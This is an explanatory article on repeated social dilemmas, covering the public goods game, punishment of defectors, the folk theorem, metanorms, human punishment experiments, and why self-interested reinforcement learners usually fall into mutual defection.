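# Punishing Defectors and Reaching Good Equilibria: Repeated Social Dilemmas as Tests of Learned Cooperation

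## What is an iterated social dilemma, and why test learning agents in one?

In a social dilemma, everyone in a group would be better off if all contributed to a common effort, but each member gains by leaving it to others or fears that the others will do so. Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025), in *Collective cooperative intelligence*, point out that fisheries, the atmosphere, public infrastructure and healthcare all depend on people overcoming such dilemmas. The social sciences began studying the problem seriously in the 1960s. *Review of The Logic of Collective Action* credits two works in particular: Mancur Olson's 1965 book on why people with a common interest often fail to act on it, and Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons" (1968), about a shared resource that its users ruin.

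Researchers study social dilemmas using games. A game specifies the players, the moves each can make, and the numerical payoff each receives for every combination of moves. In an iterated (or repeated) game, the same players meet for many rounds and can react to earlier rounds. Computer scientists use these games to test whether programs that learn from experience to increase their own payoffs can reach cooperation and maintain it when one of them stops cooperating.

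### The basic games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives a version in which each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 points and the cooperator loses 0.5. Defecting earns a player half a point more whatever the other does, but if both players defect for that reason, they each get 0 when they could have had 1 by cooperating.

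The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. Each player holds some tokens and decides how many to put in a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally, whatever each player gave. With four players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, each token put in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so the giver loses 0.6 while each of the other three gains 0.4. If all four give everything, the pot grows from 80 to 128 and each earns 32. If one player defects (or free rides) by giving nothing while the others give everything, the pot grows from 60 to 96 and each player receives 24. The defector also keeps its original 20, so it ends with 44 while the others end with 24. If nobody gives, everyone stays at 20.

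| Players who give all 20 | Each giver earns | Each defector earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |

A player who switches from giving to keeping gains 12 tokens, no matter how many others give, but the group loses 12. This conflict exists whenever the multiplier is above 1, so that a gift increases the group's total, and below 4, the number of players, so that the giver gets back less than they gave.

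People who share a resource are tempted to take too much of it. Barfuss and colleagues model the damage with two players in an environment that is either prosperous or degraded. In every round, each defector adds 0.1 to the chance of a collapse. After a collapse, both players lose 5 points a round until the environment recovers, which has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each round. If both players always defect, the environment collapses after five rounds on average and then stays degraded for an average of 100 rounds.

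The stag hunt differs from all of these in its motive for defecting, which is doubt about the partner rather than greed. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. Dafoe and colleagues set the payoffs at 1 each for the shared stag, 0 for a hare, and −1.2 for a hunter who goes after the stag alone. Nobody gains by deserting a partner who hunts stag, but a hunter who thinks the partner is less than about 55% likely to join does better with the hare.

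### Equilibrium, welfare and repetition

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. When played once, the prisoner's dilemma has a single equilibrium, in which both players defect, and the four-player public goods game has a single equilibrium, in which nobody gives. In the stag hunt, it is an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. Some equilibria are better for the group than others, and they can be compared by their welfare, usually measured as the sum of the players' payoffs. In the public goods game, this sum is 128 when all four players give and 80 when none does.

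Repetition enlarges the set of equilibria because a strategy can now be a rule for reacting to others. Tit-for-tat, the most famous such rule, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Against tit-for-tat, a permanent defector in the prisoner's dilemma above gets 1.5 once and 0 from then on, so a cooperator, who gets 1 every round, is ahead after two rounds. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium if the players care enough about later rounds. Game theorists represent this with the discount factor, delta, which is the weight of the next round relative to the current one, or the probability that there is a next round.

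Mutual defection, the bad equilibrium of the single game, is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, because a player gains nothing by cooperating alone if every partner always defects. Many other equilibria lie between mutual defection and full cooperation, a result game theorists call the folk theorem.

It also matters whether the players know when the game will end. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both players defect in it. Their choices in the second-to-last round then can't affect the last one, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Dafoe and colleagues note that this happens only if the players know the length of the game, know that the other knows it, and can carry the reasoning back through every round. Players who reason through fewer steps can keep cooperating for a while, one of several cases in this subject where better reasoning does not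 lead to more cooperation.

### How a reinforcement learner plays

A game theorist's player knows the payoff table. A reinforcement learner usually does not. It starts with a more or less random policy, that is, a rule that assigns a probability to each move in each situation. It observes the situation, moves, receives a number called the reward, and shifts its probabilities towards the moves that brought more reward than it expected. Barfuss and colleagues write an idealised version of this step as

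new probability of a move = old probability × exp(α × E) / Z

where α is the learning rate, E is the average prediction error for that move (how much more reward it brought, future rewards included, than the learner had expected), and Z rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Four such learners play the public goods game. Each starts with an equal chance of giving or keeping its 20 tokens and considers only its reward in the current round. Keeping the tokens earns a learner 12 more than giving them. With α at 0.05, one step raises the chance of keeping from 50% to about 65%, and five steps raise it to about 95%. Average earnings fall from 26 tokens towards 20, even though each learner improved its own reward at every step, given what the others were doing.

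Learners of this kind are independent learners, meaning that each improves its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment. A learner that gives weight to later rounds, and whose policy can depend on what the others did, also has to learn that defecting now may reduce its reward later. It has to learn this by trial and error while its partners are changing their own behaviour.

### Free-riding and getting started

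A group that wants to cooperate has to keep its members from free-riding, and it may also have to get them to start cooperating on the same thing. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) calls these the free-rider problem and the start-up problem, terms from a 1993 work by the sociologists Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver. Early in learning, when few agents contribute, an agent defects for fear that too few others will join in. Later, when most contribute, an agent defects out of greed.

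The four-player game has only the free-rider problem, but a small change adds the start-up problem. Suppose there are two pots, and the experimenter multiplies a pot only if it holds at least 60 tokens. If all four players give all their tokens to the same pot, each earns 32 as before. If two give everything to one pot and two to the other, each pot holds 40 tokens and neither is multiplied. Each player then gets back a quarter of the 80 tokens, which is 20, the same as if nobody had given anything. Vinitsky and colleagues built a simulated world with this property, in which agents must clean up one of two kinds of pollution before apples will grow. If they clean both kinds equally, no apples grow.

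Some groups struggle mainly with free-riding and others mainly with getting started, depending on how contributions turn into results. Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985), in *A Theory of the Critical Mass*, illustrate this with a neighbourhood of 1,000 homes that needs $100,000 in legal fees to save its school. Suppose the first dollars barely raise the chance of winning and the last ones provide nearly all of the increase. A homeowner who would lose $30,000 from the closure can contribute $10,000, but on its own this raises the chance of winning by only 0.0156, which is worth $468 to him, so he loses $9,532. If he knew that his gift would lead his neighbours to contribute the other $90,000, he would gain $20,000 after subtracting his contribution. His best choice therefore depends on what he expects his neighbours to do, unlike in the ordinary public goods game, where giving loses money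 whatever the others do. One remedy in the article is an all-or-none agreement, under which everyone gets their money back if anyone fails to pay.

Heckathorn (1996) explained that a prisoner's dilemma turns into an assurance game, another name for the stag hunt, when returns accelerate sharply enough with each contribution. Cooperation is also harder to start in a larger group, because even people who are able and willing to begin have more trouble finding out who else is interested and how best to work together (Centola, 2013).

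Experiments with learning agents can separate free-riding from disagreement over which outcome to aim for. In Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, 24 independent learners eat berries that ripen faster the more bushes carry the same colour. Replanting a bush helps everyone later but takes time the planter could have spent eating. When the field started out in a single colour, the agents kept it that way and harvested the maximum, even if most of them would have preferred another colour. When the field started out in five colours and all the agents had the same favourite, they stopped investing once about 58% of the berries were of one colour, because each then did better by eating and leaving the planting to others. Since the agents agreed on the colour, this shortfall was due to free-riding. When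 Köster and colleagues then divided the agents into four equal groups with different favourites, the harvest fell further. The groups worked towards different colours and none made much progress, so a remedy for free-riding alone would not have repaired this further loss.

### From Axelrod's tournaments to tests of learning agents

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs that would play the iterated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Tit-for-tat, one of the simplest entries, did best. Dafoe and colleagues review the properties that Axelrod's analysis made famous. Tit-for-tat is nice, because it begins by cooperating, and provocable, so others do not benefit from defecting against it. It is also forgiving, because it returns to cooperation as soon as the other player does, and clear enough for others to work out what it is doing.

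The tournaments showed that cooperation could do well among self-interested programs without anybody enforcing it. But the programs met only in pairs, and people had written their rules in advance, so no program had to discover that cooperation was worthwhile. Cooperating was also a single labelled move. Later experiments have often used a simulated world instead, as in the berry game, where an agent has to learn which long sequences of movement and action amount to cooperating. Researchers call such a game a sequential social dilemma.

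For a long time, AI research put more effort into other problems than into social dilemmas. Its celebrated successes, in backgammon, chess, go and poker, came in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Dafoe and colleagues used keywords to classify papers and made a rough count of citations to multi-agent work. Studies of pure conflict received around 10–15% of these citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers, compared with 2% in economics papers. Their essay, written for a 2020 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, called for a field of "Cooperative AI" that would give social dilemmas more attention, partly for practical reasons. Machines such as self-driving cars will act for different owners whose interests partly conflict, and systems already in use may lock in poor equilibria that are hard to leave.

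The essay asks for tasks in which cooperation is crucial to success, "non-trivial, learnable, and measurable". Iterated social dilemmas fit that description fairly well. The score is a sum of payoffs, and the experimenter knows what full cooperation would have earned. No player can reach the good outcome through its own skill alone. In a two-player game of pure conflict, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player a minimum result whatever the opponent does. In the four-player public goods game, a player can guarantee itself at most 20 tokens, by giving nothing, and the other 12 it would earn under full cooperation depend on the other three players.

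The same learners can also end up in a good equilibrium or a bad one. In the collapsing environment of Barfuss and colleagues, learners with a discount factor below 0.7 always ended in full defection, and those above 0.85 always ended in full cooperation. Between these values, both outcomes were stable, and the learners' starting point determined which one they reached. Near the line dividing starting points that led to cooperation from those that led to defection, a tiny difference in one agent's initial willingness to cooperate could change the outcome. Two of the runs closest to that line seemed to settle after about 180 steps and stayed there for over 200 more before moving to very different outcomes, so an experimenter who stopped at step 300 would have recorded the same result for both. Experimenters therefore need to establish which equilibrium a group reaches, from how many starting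 points, and whether it stays there. Dafoe and colleagues think reaching a cooperative equilibrium is often harder than sustaining one, because players who have never cooperated have not experienced its benefits.

Finally, defection is harder to punish in larger groups. With two players, tit-for-tat punishes only the player who defected. Now suppose one of the four players keeps its tokens, and a second responds by keeping its own in the next round. The original defector's earnings drop from 44 to 36, but the earnings of the two players who kept giving also drop, from 24 to 16, which is less than they would earn if nobody gave. These two may also mistake the punisher for another free rider, since both the punisher and the defector put nothing in the pot. If players see only the size of the pot, they cannot tell who defected. Barfuss and colleagues conclude that cooperation through reciprocity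 is hard to stabilise in large groups of mostly anonymous participants.

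## When does punishing defectors make cooperation stable?

Players can punish a defector by no longer cooperating, without fines or special powers. The defector then loses the benefit of the others' cooperation. If the players care enough about later rounds, this threat alone can keep everyone cooperating. Game theorists call this result the folk theorem because they knew it for years before anyone published a proof.

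Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, state the folk theorem in terms of each player's reservation value, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as it can. If some pattern of moves gives every player an average payoff above its reservation value, then the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with exactly those payoffs, provided the players discount the future little enough. In the proof, everyone follows the pattern until one player deviates, and the others then hold that player to its reservation value forever. A sufficiently patient player would lose more from this punishment than it could gain from one round of deviating.

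In the four-player public goods game, a player can guarantee itself 20 tokens a round by giving nothing, so 20 is its reservation value. Full contribution pays each player 32 and can be an equilibrium, but so can everyone giving 2 tokens a round and earning 21.2. Three players can even give everything forever while the fourth gives nothing, because the three still earn 24 each. A contributor who stopped would gain 12 tokens once, but if the others responded by stopping too, it would earn 4 fewer tokens in every later round. That threat is enough to keep it giving if delta is at least 0.75. The folk theorem therefore allows both full cooperation and a permanent free rider, and does not predict which will occur.

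These equilibria depend on threats, and a threat works only if the players would carry it out. Game theorists call an equilibrium perfect if no player would gain by changing its strategy at any point in the game, including after someone has defected. In the public goods game, the threat to stop contributing for good passes this test. Once the others give nothing, a player who puts in 20 tokens gets only 8 back, so each player does better by giving nothing too.

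Other punishments hurt the punisher. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, the punisher loses 2 points in each round of punishment while the defector gets 0. The punisher will go through with this only under threat of a longer punishment, which needs a still longer one to enforce it, and so on. These threats eventually fail when players discount the future, because distant rounds count for too little. With two players, their solution is for both to punish each other for a fixed number of rounds, starting again if either stops early, and then return to cooperating. In larger groups, the others punish the defector for a limited time and then move to an arrangement that gives them slightly more than a player who had shirked punishing would get. This works only if the group can reward the punishers without also rewarding the defector. That is impossible in a three-player game where everyone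 always gets the same payoff, and the theorem fails there for perfect equilibria.

Fudenberg and Maskin show that cooperation can survive a known last round if players have a small doubt about each other. Without that doubt, self-interested players would defect in the last round, therefore also in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Now suppose there is a slight chance that a player is "crazy", meaning that it will cooperate until somebody defects, whatever its own interest. In a long enough game, self-interested players then cooperate in all but the last stretch. Other kinds of craziness support other outcomes, and in two-player games the right kind can support almost any outcome that the infinite game allows.

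### How much patience a group needs

Suppose that N players can each give or keep one unit, that the experimenter multiplies the pot by r, and that everyone stops giving forever after a single defection. A player who keeps its unit gains 1 − r/N in that round, because it would have received only r/N of its gift back. In every later round it earns 1 when it could have earned r. A loss of r − 1 in every round from the next one on is worth (r − 1) × δ/(1 − δ) today, where δ is the discount factor. Cooperation is an equilibrium if the gain is no larger than this loss, which works out as

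δ ≥ (N − r) / (r(N − 1))

In the four-player example, with r at 1.6, a defector gains 12 tokens once and then loses 12 in every later round, so delta must be at least 0.5. No other pattern of withholding could keep all four players giving at a lower delta, because the group already holds the defector to its reservation value. Fudenberg and Maskin give a version of the prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold. Its only equilibrium is permanent defection when delta is below 0.5, but at exactly 0.5 it has many others, including full cooperation.

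The effect of group size depends on what happens to the multiplier as the group grows.

| Players | Lowest delta if the multiplier stays at 1.6 | Lowest delta if each token always returns 0.4 to every player |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.02 |

With a fixed multiplier, a larger group divides the same proceeds among more people, as with a shared catch of fish. Givers get almost nothing back from their own gifts, and the threshold rises towards 1/r, which is 0.625 here. A streetlight is closer to the last column, because each resident gets the same light however many neighbours there are. In a group of 100 with a fixed return of 0.4, a defector gains 12 tokens and then loses 780 in every later round, so cooperation requires hardly any patience. Cooperation is therefore not always harder to sustain in a large group, at least when nobody makes mistakes.

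### What accidents do to a large group

Now suppose that each player who means to give fails to do so 2% of the time, and that the others cannot tell an accident from a choice. Four players get through a round without an accidental defection 92% of the time (0.98⁴), but a hundred players do so only 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). If everyone stops cooperating forever after one defection, cooperation lasts about 13 rounds on average with four players and barely more than one with a hundred.

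Accidents also weaken the threat of punishment, because a player has less reason to protect cooperation that will soon end anyway. For four players, the delta needed rises only from 0.5 to about 0.54, but for a hundred players with a multiplier of 1.6, no delta is high enough. A player gains 19.7 tokens by keeping its tokens. If it gives them instead, there is still an 86% chance that one of the other 99 players slips and ends cooperation in the same round, so giving protects less than 2 tokens of expected future earnings.

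The group can be more forgiving and stop cooperating for two rounds before starting again. This deters players from defecting if their delta is above about 0.62 without accidents, or about 0.7 in a group of four with accidents. Four players would then attempt to cooperate in about 87% of rounds, but a hundred would do so in only 37%, even if they all followed the rule.

Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, in *Supplementary Information for Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, describe a similar limit in populations whose members meet in random pairs. Players who know nothing about each other's past can still enforce cooperation by contagion, in which each victim of a defection also starts to defect, until defection spreads through the population. This works only if the population is small relative to the players' patience. They instead give each player a record that counts its defections.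 Two players cooperate only if both counts are below a fixed threshold, so a few false entries do no harm.

Even so, individual records do not always support cooperation. Whether they do depends on g, the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator, and l, the loss from cooperating with a defector, with payoffs scaled so that mutual cooperation yields 1 and mutual defection yields 0. As lives grow long and errors become rare, the largest share of cooperators that Clark and colleagues can sustain with this rule approaches l/(1 + l) if g is below that figure, and zero otherwise. With g at 0.5 and l at 2, two thirds of the population can be cooperators. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Dafoe and colleagues use, a lone defector gets 1.5 and its partner loses 0.5, so g and l are both 0.5. Then l/(1 + l) is one third, which is less than g, and the rule sustains no cooperation. A player's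 count also rises when it defects against a defector, so punishing worsens the punisher's own record, and a player close to the limit will punish only if it would lose a lot by cooperating with a defector.

### Fining the defector

Players who punish a defector by withholding tokens from a shared pot also hurt those who kept giving, which is a reason to use a sanction that affects only the defector, such as a fine.

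Suppose the four players can see what each of them gave and then fine one another, paying 1 token for each fine that takes 3 from its target. One player keeps its 20 tokens and gains 12 by doing so. Four fines cancel that gain, and a fifth would turn it into a loss. The four fines cost the punishers 4 tokens and the defector 12, which lowers the group's total for the round from 116 to 100. If the defector then goes back to giving, the group's total is 12 tokens higher in each later round than if it had kept defecting, so the group makes up the 16 lost tokens by the second of those rounds. If the fines don't change the defector's behavior, they only make the group poorer.

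Because the fine arrives in the same round, it deters even a player who doesn't care about the future. It also works better when players defect by accident. At an error rate of 2%, four players average 0.08 accidental defections a round. Fining each of them destroys about 1.3 tokens a round on average, or 1% of what full cooperation produces. In a group of 100 with a multiplier of 1.6, it takes seven fines to outweigh the gain from defecting, and there are two accidental defections a round on average. The fines then destroy 56 of 3,200 tokens, still less than 2%, and everyone else keeps cooperating.

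But somebody has to pay for the fines. If four fines are enough to make the defector give in the next round, one of the three givers faces these outcomes:

| Who pays for the four fines | This giver earns now | Next round | Over both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| This giver | 20 | 32 | 52 |
| Another giver | 24 | 32 | 56 |
| Nobody | 24 | 24 | 48 |

A giver who is sure that nobody else will act should pay to punish the defector, because it spends 4 tokens and gets 8 back. It does even better if another giver pays instead, but if all three wait for each other, the defector goes unpunished. In a group that will never meet again, the 8 tokens go to the defector's next partners, so a giver who pays loses 4 tokens and gets nothing back.

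A player who cooperates but leaves others to impose the fines is a second-order free rider. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe punishers as providing a public good that such players exploit. They also report a result from *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) that fits the table above. If punishers gain more than they lose by punishing, they can spread at first, but they cannot become more than modestly common, because a player does better to stop punishing once enough others do it.

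The second-order problem is smaller than the original one, though, and Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) build their explanation on this difference in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*. A contributor in the four-player game gives up 12 tokens a round compared with a defector, however many defectors there are, whereas a punisher's extra cost shrinks as defectors become rare. If the only defections are accidents and the three other players split the cost of each set of fines, punishing costs each player about 0.08 tokens a round. These accidents keep the cost above zero, so punishers still decline within their own group, but slowly enough for competition between groups to make up for it. Henrich and Boyd rely instead on people's tendency to copy the majority, which can be weak if the cost of punishing is small.

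### Punishing those who do not punish

In 1986, Robert Axelrod, who ran the prisoner's dilemma tournaments, proposed a more direct remedy: a metanorm, under which agents also punish anyone who sees a defection and doesn't punish it.

Axelrod tested the idea on 20 simulated agents, each with a boldness and a vengefulness between 0 and 1. When an agent defects, it gains 3 points and every other agent loses 1. Before choosing, it learns the chance that any given agent will see it, and it defects if its boldness is higher than this chance. An agent that sees the defection punishes with a probability equal to its vengefulness. The punisher then loses 2 points and the defector loses 9. After four rounds, the highest scorers leave two copies of themselves in the next generation and the lowest scorers leave none, with occasional random mutations. Vengeful agents lose points by punishing, so vengefulness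 tends to die out and boldness takes over. Axelrod then added the metanorm, using the same point losses and the same vengefulness for both kinds of punishment. In all five of his runs, each 100 generations long, the agents came to punish reliably and hardly ever defected.

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt Axelrod's model and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it had usually collapsed.

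The norm collapses because it deters almost all defection. When everyone is vengeful, an agent defects only if the chance of being seen is very low, around 2%. An agent that sees the defection and doesn't punish it is just as unlikely to be seen, so it has no reason to accept the loss of points that punishing brings. Forgiving agents gain a small advantage, vengefulness gradually declines, and by the time defections become common, too few punishers remain to stop them. Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this by raising the reward for defecting from 3 points to 10, which made the norm hold in almost all runs. The stronger temptation led to more visible defections, which exposed the agents that failed to punish.

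Galan and Izquierdo also found that the result depended on arbitrary details of Axelrod's model. A defector gained 3 points but could lose as many as 171 if all 19 other agents punished it, and an agent could lose far more for failing to punish. When they cut the points lost by metapunishers and their targets to a tenth, which they thought more realistic, the norm collapsed quickly. It also did worse under other plausible rules for choosing which agents to copy.

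*The evolution of metanorms* (2009) reports a replication and extension of Axelrod's model, with results that generally supported his. Galan and Izquierdo thought the norm was unlikely to last unless an agent's readiness to punish defectors was tied to its readiness to punish non-punishers, since an agent could otherwise follow the norm and avoid the losses from enforcing it. The 2009 results did not support the need for this tie. Still, Galan and Izquierdo's million-generation runs are good evidence that Axelrod's five short runs could not show whether a metanorm lasts.

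Where such enforcement does last, it can stabilise rules that help nobody, as the words "or anything else" in the title of Boyd and Richerson's paper suggest. Suppose the four players have a rule to burn 5 tokens each in every round. If one refuses, each of the other three spends 1 token to fine that player 3, so the refuser saves 5 tokens and loses 9. If one of the three does not fine the refuser, the other two fine that player as well, who saves 1 token and loses 6. Nobody gains by breaking the rule alone, and everyone is needlessly 5 tokens poorer each round. The same argument applies to a rule to fill the pot, so stable punishment is no evidence that a group has reached a high-welfare equilibrium.

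### Defectors who protect the punishers

The metanorm simulations suggest that a group needs some defections to maintain the habit of punishing. Sasaki and Uchida (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection*, using a mathematical model in which defectors never disappear.

In their game, players meet in random pairs, and a donor can pay a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b. The population contains defectors who never help, unconditional helpers who always help and never punish, and punishers. A punisher who received help in the previous round helps its next partner regardless of reputation. Otherwise, it helps partners with a good reputation and pays γ to take β from partners with a bad one. A player keeps a good reputation only by following this rule exactly. Types that earn more than average become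 more common.

The unconditional helpers are the second-order free riders here. In a population without defectors, nobody has to punish, so helpers and punishers behave alike. If following the punishers' more complicated rule lowers their payoff even slightly, the helpers take over, and defectors can then exploit them. When defectors are present, a helper sooner or later helps one of them, gets a bad reputation and suffers the same punishment as the defectors. Helping also lowers its payoff by c, so it always earns c less than a defector. The helpers die out, and a stable mixture of punishers and defectors remains.

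Sasaki and Uchida plot the case where b is 3, c is 1, β is 1.5 and γ is 0.5. The stable mixture under their formulas is about 70% punishers and 30% defectors, with an average payoff of 1.13. With the same rule but no punishment, half the population are defectors and the average payoff is 0.75. Punishment produces a net gain in this case, although everyone would earn 2 if everybody helped.

Punishment also creates a risk by adding a second stable outcome, in which everyone defects. In this example, the population ends up there if punishers start at less than about 18%, whereas without punishment it reaches its half-and-half mixture from almost any starting point. Sasaki and Uchida also assume an infinite population in which everyone knows everyone's reputation and nobody misjudges it. These assumptions are generous for a theory of punishment, and they acknowledge earlier work in which refusing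 to help people with bad reputations usually did better than giving up some of one's own payoff to punish them.

### What people do when they can punish

If people cared only about their own earnings, and everyone knew this, nobody would pay to fine another player in the last round of an experiment. By the same backward reasoning as before, nobody would do so in any earlier round either. Economists have tested this prediction many times, often with the same four-player public goods game.

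In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) had people play ten rounds without punishment and ten in which they could see what each of the others had given and pay to reduce one another's earnings. Players punished free riders heavily, and more heavily the further they fell below the group's standard, even though punishing brought no material gain. In groups that stayed together, contributions rose close to the full 20 tokens with punishment, but fell to a small fraction of that by the end without it.

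People in a lasting group might punish so that their partners treat them better later. The same two economists ruled this out in *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002). They mixed 240 students into new groups for each of six rounds, so that nobody met the same person twice. A token spent on punishment took 3 from its target, but it was a pure loss to the punisher, who would never benefit from the target's better behaviour. About 84% of the students still punished somebody at least once. In the last round with punishment, about 39% gave all their tokens, and in the last round without it, about 59% gave nothing.

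People do not seem to expect punishment to work until they have seen it. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let 84 people choose before each of 30 rounds between a group with sanctions and a group without. Only about a third chose sanctions at first. By the end more than 90% did, and they were contributing nearly everything, while contributions in the group without sanctions had fallen to almost nothing. Many who switched had been free riders, but they began to contribute and often to punish others. Since people could leave, members of the group with sanctions stayed only because they earned more there, an advantage that most groups in the theory do not have. Researchers have since tested language models with the same design.

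People who can punish others do not always want more cooperation. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial punishment across societies*, ran the four-player game in 16 cities, where players again paid 1 token to fine someone 3. In some cities, players punished people who had given as much as they had or more, nearly as hard as they punished free riders. Some of this was probably revenge for earlier fines. Average contributions with punishment ranged from 18 tokens in Boston to 5.7 in Athens, so an experiment in Boston alone would have made punishment look far more dependable than it is.

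Higher contributions also do not guarantee higher earnings. In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008) had 104 people in Boston play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a third option, punishment, which cost the punisher 1 unit and the partner 4. This option made cooperation more common but did not raise average earnings. The people who punished most earned the least, and the top earners responded to defection by defecting themselves. With only two players, defecting in return harms only the defector, so there was less need for a separate punishment than there is in a group.

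The length of the game also matters, as the fine calculation suggests, because the cost of punishment comes first and the benefit builds up over later rounds. *The long-run benefits of punishment* (Gächter, Renner and Sefton, 2008) compared games of 10 and 50 rounds. Groups that could punish earned no more than groups that could not in the short games, but clearly more in the long games, because they had little need to punish anyone after the early rounds.

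## Why do learners that seek their own reward usually defect, and what changes that?

People come to an experiment already inclined to punish free riders. A learner that starts from a random policy lacks this inclination and has to discover by trial and error that cooperation can increase its reward.

It pays only if the partner reacts to it. Suppose that cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the partner 2. The partner cooperates with probability p after the player has cooperated, and with probability q after the player has defected. By cooperating now, the player gives up 1 point and raises its chance of receiving 2 points in the next round by p − q. With a discount factor of δ, cooperating therefore pays only if

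2 × δ × (p − q) ≥ 1

At a delta of 0.8, the gap between p and q must be at least 0.625. Tit-for-tat has a gap of 1, because its p is 1 and its q is 0. A partner who always cooperates or always defects has a gap of 0, so a self-interested player does best to defect against either.

An untrained learner usually has almost no gap, because it has not yet learned to treat the two situations differently. Even if p and q were drawn at random between 0 and 1, only about 7% of partners would have a gap of 0.625 or more. A learner therefore tends to learn early on that defecting brings more reward, while its partner learns the same from it.

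### How two learners end up defecting

In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) work out how a player's average payoff depends on its own p and q when the future counts as much as the present. If the partner's p exceeds its q by more than the cost of cooperating divided by its benefit, which is 0.5 here, the player earns more by raising both its own p and q. If the gap is smaller, it earns more by lowering both. How much each probability matters depends on how often the partner cooperates, since the player uses p only after the partner has cooperated and q only after the partner has defected.

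Suppose two learners follow these formulas, both starting with p and q at 0.5. In each step, each learner changes each probability by a tenth of the slope of its own payoff.

| Learning steps | p | q | Gap | How often each cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 35% |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 17% |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 | 0% |

As cooperation becomes rare, p matters less to the learners' payoffs and falls more slowly than q, but the gap between them grows to only 0.27 by the time cooperation stops. If the learners had started with p at 0.9 and q at 0.3, each would have gained by cooperating more, and the same rule would have taken them to full cooperation within a few steps.

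The learners are not directly trained to widen the gap, because doing so brings no immediate reward. A player benefits from its own gap only after its partner has learned that cooperation will be returned, and an independent learner does not take this later benefit into account.

Simulations confirm that two selfish learners rarely reach cooperation. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) used the same cost and benefit and gave 100,000 pairs of learners random starting strategies, which could depend on both players' last moves. Each learner repeatedly tried a small change to its strategy and kept it if its own payoff rose. About 6% of the pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and the vast majority ended in mutual defection. Cooperation became more likely as its benefit rose relative to its cost, as the reciprocity condition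 suggests.

Starting from mutual cooperation does not solve the problem either. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, trained pairs of agents that remembered the last round and began every game as if both had just cooperated. The agents could have learned tit-for-tat, and the payoffs were well within the range where people learn to cooperate. Yet they cooperated reliably only when cooperating was the better move even in a single round, which meant the game was no longer a social dilemma. Even with memory, learners are often more likely to end up in mutual defection than in a cooperative equilibrium.

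Whether a learner that seeks its own reward defects depends more on its partner than on the learner itself. In 1996, Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites trained reinforcement learners on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. The learners all learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, which always answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, but they had difficulty when their partner was also learning.

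In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues extended this research to sequential social dilemmas in simulated worlds. In one world, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from the game. Independent learners fired more often when apples were scarce, so how much conflict selfish learning leads to depends on the environment as well as the learning rule.

### Learning from many partners

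Selfish learners can do much better if they keep changing partners. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, simulated 1,000 players in a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. After each long game, both players took a small step towards a strategy that would have earned them more against that partner. In fixed pairs, the average payoff ended slightly above 1. When players drew new partners after every game, the average fell at first but then rose to 3, so the whole population had learned to cooperate.

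Most players learn to defect early on, whether or not they change partners. But a few start out close to tit-for-tat by chance, and some of these would still return cooperation after defection has spread. Such a player can influence only one partner in a fixed pair, but when players change partners, it meets many defectors. Each of them would gain by cooperating with it, and cooperation spreads from there.

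This works only if the group is large enough, and McAvoy and colleagues found no simple rule for how large that is. It also fails if everyone starts by always defecting, because then nobody makes cooperation worthwhile. Changing partners even does harm in some games, such as the battle of the sexes, in which two players do best if one gives way to the other's preference. Fixed pairs quickly settled who would give way, but players who kept meeting new partners had trouble doing so.

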